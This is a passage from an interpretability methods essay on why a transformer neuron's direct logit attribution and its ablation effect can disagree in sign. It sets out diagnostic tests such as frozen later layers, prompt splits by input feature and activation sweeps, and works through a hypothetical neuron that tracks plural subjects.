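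Nobody knows the real starting probabilities for mixed carriers and counterweights. Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Signal in the Noise*, call polysemanticity "pervasive in language models", which suggests a high probability for mixed carriers. The compact neuron circuits that Arora and colleagues found suggest a lower one. But neither result concerns opposite effects on one pair of tokens, and a neuron that mixes features will be a mixed carrier for only some pairs. For counterweights, the best figure comes from Ahmad and colleagues, who found that 52 of the 81 components they selected oppose a neuron, but this figure does not count the neurons whose sign those components reverse.

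The rate also depends on how a researcher chooses which neurons to test. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) scored neurons in Pythia-1B with a gradient that stops at later MLP blocks, and acknowledges that this underweights neurons that work through those blocks. If the gradient passes through those blocks, an early neuron and the later neuron that passes on its signal can both get credit for the same effect. The choice made little difference to that study's finding about how the circuit develops in training, but it would matter in a survey of mismatches, because ranking neurons by direct effect gives a different shortlist than ranking them by total effect.

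No published study seems to relate the rate of sign mismatches to an independent measure of mixing. Such a study could be fairly small. If the true rates were 10% among mixed carriers and 2% among other neurons, it would need about 135 neurons per group, by a standard calculation, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. If the rates were 16% and 8%, it would need about 255 per group. Sorting the neurons into groups without using their DLA or ablation effects would be harder. ROTATE, the method that splits a neuron's weights into vocabulary channels, could measure how many features a neuron carries, but not whether they oppose each other.

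### Tests that separate the explanations

Five further tests go beyond the mismatch itself. A researcher can:

- freeze later layers while zeroing the neuron, as in path patching
- split the prompts by input feature and measure each group separately
- sweep the activation through a range of values on the same prompt
- remove one component of the write vector, so that the neuron stops writing in the direction that a suspected opponent reads
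- hold suspected opposing components at their clean values while zeroing the neuron.

The table shows what three explanations predict for a neuron with a positive DLA. It assumes zero ablation and a fixed normalization scale.

| Test | One feature and a counterweight | Neuron responds to two features | Neuron writes a second feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze later layers | Ablation effect equals DLA | Ablation effect equals DLA | Ablation effect equals DLA |
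| Split prompts by input feature | Second feature doesn't change the activation | Each feature changes the activation; effect is positive with one alone and negative with the other alone | Second feature doesn't change the activation but can change the sign of the effect |
| Sweep the activation | Target's lead falls as activation rises, wherever the counterweight is active | Lead can rise over one feature's usual range and fall over the other's | Lead falls where the component that reads the second feature is active |
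| Remove one component of the write vector | Effect turns positive without the part the counterweight reads | Effect turns positive on prompts with the opposing feature | Effect turns positive without the second feature's part |
| Hold opposing components fixed | Effect turns positive | Effect turns positive on prompts with the opposing feature | Effect turns positive |

Freezing the later layers tests the second premise, because if the effect stays negative, the cause must be the settings or a bug. The test cannot show which of the three explanations is correct.

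Holding a component fixed and trimming the write vector show which later component reverses the sign and what it reads, but not whether that component responds to a second feature. Testing that still requires the earlier check with prompts such as "Titanic", which contain the second feature but don't activate the neuron.

Splitting prompts is the most direct test of what the neuron responds to. The word-sense experiment by Ait Hou and Hwa shows that it can work. On 53 ambiguous words in GPT-2, ablating sense-selective neurons was 6.6 times as specific to the intended sense as ablating sense-blind ones. For the word "match", ablating sense-blind neurons in one layer damaged both senses equally. The contrast may be weaker in large models. Ablating sense-selective neurons changed the output 3 to 5 times as much as ablating matched groups of other neurons in models with up to 345 million parameters,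 but only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much in models with 12 to 13 billion parameters.

### Diagnosing the 100-prompt neuron

The neuron that responded to feature A on 80 prompts and feature B on 20 had a mean DLA of +0.12 and a mean ablation effect of −0.12. In this example, A is a plural subject, as in "The keys to the cabinet", and B is a plural noun that is not the subject, as in "The key to the cabinets". The neuron's activation is 1 with A and 2 with B, and a later neuron lowers the logit for "are" whenever that activation exceeds 1.5.

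Now take a rival neuron that responds to one feature, with an activation of 1.2 on all 100 prompts. Each unit of activation adds 0.1 directly to the lead of "are", and a linear counterweight subtracts 0.2. Its mean DLA and mean ablation effect are also +0.12 and −0.12, so the averages cannot tell the two neurons apart. The tests would give these ablation effects, all of them invented:

| Test | Mixed neuron, A prompts | Mixed neuron, B prompts | One-feature neuron, all prompts |
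|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ablation | +0.1 | −1.0 | −0.12 |
| Later layers frozen | +0.1 | +0.2 | +0.12 |
| Activation set to 1, compared with 0 | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Activation set to 2, compared with 0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| Part of the write vector that the opponent reads removed | +0.1 | +0.2 | +0.12 |
| Opponent held fixed | +0.1 | +0.2 | +0.12 |

Freezing the layers, trimming the write vector and holding the opponent fixed make both neurons' effects positive on every prompt. Only splitting the prompts into groups and sweeping the activation distinguish the two neurons. An effect of −0.12 in both groups, with a lead that falls steadily as the activation rises, points to a counterweight. Effects of +0.1 in one group and −1.0 in the other, with a lead that bends between the two usual activations, point to a mixed carrier.

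The sweep also shows that the information about B comes from the strength of this neuron's output. Raising the activation to 2 on an A prompt produces the same −1.0 as on a B prompt, so the later neuron needs no other signal that B is present. If A prompts had stayed positive at 2 and B prompts negative at 1, some other part of the model would have to be distinguishing A from B.

Some choices of B prompts can't distinguish a mixed neuron from one that only counts plural nouns. If the 20 prompts had been like "The keys to the cabinets", with two plural nouns, a counting neuron would have an activation of 1 on the 80 prompts and 2 on the 20, and would produce every number in the columns for the mixed neuron. The researcher can tell the two apart by changing one noun at a time. "The key to the cabinets" gives an activation of 2 and an effect of −1.0 for the mixed neuron, but an activation of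 1 and an effect of +0.1 for the counting neuron.

### A control within the same prompt

Prompts with A and prompts with B always differ in other ways too, even if only in a few words. Kniazev and Fijalkow avoided this problem by measuring two outputs after a single ablation. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026), they trained an eight-layer transformer to solve Sudoku puzzles, with a separate token for each digit in each cell. In the last MLP block they found 91 neurons that each fire when a particular cell has only one possible digit left.

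They collected 1,000 boards with two such cells. On each board, they set the neuron or neurons for the cell the model was about to fill to their mean activation, and read the logits of the correct digits for both cells in the same run. The logit for the cell about to be filled fell by 11.4, while the other cell's rose by 0.66. If the ablation had simply damaged the model, both should have fallen. There are no later layers to cause the small rise, so it probably comes from the final normalization, which divides by a smaller number when a large vector is missing.

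The signs also match the weights. On average, a firing neuron's write vector adds 3.00 to the logits for its own cell and −0.02 to those for other empty cells. These figures leave out the neuron's activation on each board, so they are not DLA as defined here, and 3.00 need not match 11.4.

A researcher could use the same design on "The key to the cabinets" by ablating the neuron once and measuring the change in three logit differences: "are" minus "is", "were" minus "was", and a pair unrelated to number, such as "in" minus "on". The prompt, position and activation are the same for all three. If the ablation effect is specific to number, the first two differences should change in the same direction, and the third should hardly change. A large change in all three would suggest normalization or general disruption.

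The design can also help find a second written feature. If the plural neuron strengthens a title detector after "The Birds", zeroing it should also reduce the lead of "premiered" over "migrated". But the design can't replace the split by input feature, because one can't tell from a single prompt how the neuron would respond without A or B.

### Effects that a test can create

When we trim a write vector, we assume that the effect of removing one part reveals what that part normally does. This assumption can fail. Suppose a tiny network has an input $x$ that is either 1 or −1, and three hidden units with the values $x$, $x$ and 0. The output is the first unit plus twice the third, so it always equals $x$.

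Patching only the direction that combines the second and third units equally, using its value from the opposite input, flips the output. With $x = 1$, the units change from $(1, 1, 0)$ to $(1, 0, -1)$, and the output changes from 1 to −1. In this subspace-patching illusion, the patched direction appears to carry the answer, even though the second unit has no influence on the output and the third never varies in normal use. The patch uses the second unit's variation to activate the third. Ahmad and colleagues cite papers on both sides of the dispute over how seriously to take the illusion in real models.

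A similar mistake is possible with a single neuron's write vector. Suppose one part of the vector adds 3 to a title detector's input and another part subtracts 3. The whole neuron has no effect on the detector, but removing the first part lowers the detector's input by 3 and may change the output. So a researcher should check whether the detector also responds when the whole neuron is ablated. In the 100-prompt example it does, because the opposing neuron's activation falls from 0.5 to 0 on B prompts.

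A sweep can also create effects by pushing the activation beyond the values it takes in normal use. The four counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues plotted all began to support the correct verdict at extreme doses. One in Qwen went from −5.7 to +8.7. *Do we need sparsity afterall*, a blog post based on about 20 hours of exploratory work, describes a similar reversal for a polysemantic neuron in Gemma-2-2B. Moderate increases in its activation raised the lead of "Austin" over "the" by about 0.1 to 0.15 logits, while ablation and large changes in either direction lowered it sharply. A sweep should therefore stay within the neuron's range on ordinary text, preferably on the same kind of prompt. In the worked example, an activation of 2 is normal for B prompts but may never occur on A prompts.

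Even a careful sweep can separate features only if they produce different activations. Haider and colleagues found one GPT-2 coordinate whose activation ranges were partly separate for different classes of text, and another whose ranges were not. Both coordinates were important for every class they tested.

### Features the researcher has not thought of

The split by input feature depends on the researcher's list of features, which may not match the features the model uses. A comment on the blog post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of someone who has never heard of entropy studying a neuron that tracks it. The neuron fires more when a system gets warmer, and also when two separate gases mix, so to this person it seems to carry two unrelated features.

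A researcher could misread the 100-prompt neuron in the same way. The plural noun is farther from the verb in "The keys to the cabinet" than in "The key to the cabinets", so a neuron that tracks only how recently a plural noun appeared could have activations of 1 and 2 on these prompts. The short prompt "The keys" would test for this. Its last word is the plural noun, so a recency neuron's activation should be about 2, while a neuron that responds separately to plural subjects should stay at about 1. There will always be other candidate properties to rule out, so a split can support only the claim that the neuron mixes the features the researcher tested.

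### Nonlinear effects and interactions

Interventions on small units in a nonlinear network may also often have effects with an unexpected sign. Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, used a modified gradient to predict which units would help Llama 3.2 3B translate English words into French. They then changed the activations of a sample of the 16 units with the largest predicted benefit, one unit at a time. Changing some of these units lowered the correct word's average logit over 100 prompts, and the logit did not change in proportion to the strength of the intervention.

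These units were attention head outputs rather than MLP neurons, and the prediction came from a gradient that includes later layers rather than from DLA. The experiment also covers only one task in one model. But it produced wrong signs even though nobody had claimed that the units carried opposing features, which is a reason not to set the rate of rival explanations too low in Bayes' rule.

Ernst and colleagues also changed pairs of units in different layers and found that the best strength for one unit depended on the other. Across six tasks, the same model averaged 66% accuracy when they chose 64 units by their predicted effects and applied one shared strength, and 89% when they readjusted the units and their strengths together. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, found that intervening on two attention heads or two MLP layers together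 in GPT-2 small sometimes had more effect than the sum of the separate interventions, and sometimes less.

Holding fixed the later neurons suspected of opposing the direct effect one at a time can miss the cause of a sign mismatch, because those neurons can interact. If two of them can each reverse the sign alone, the ablation effect stays negative when only one is held fixed, so neither appears responsible. A researcher can rule them out only after holding both fixed together.
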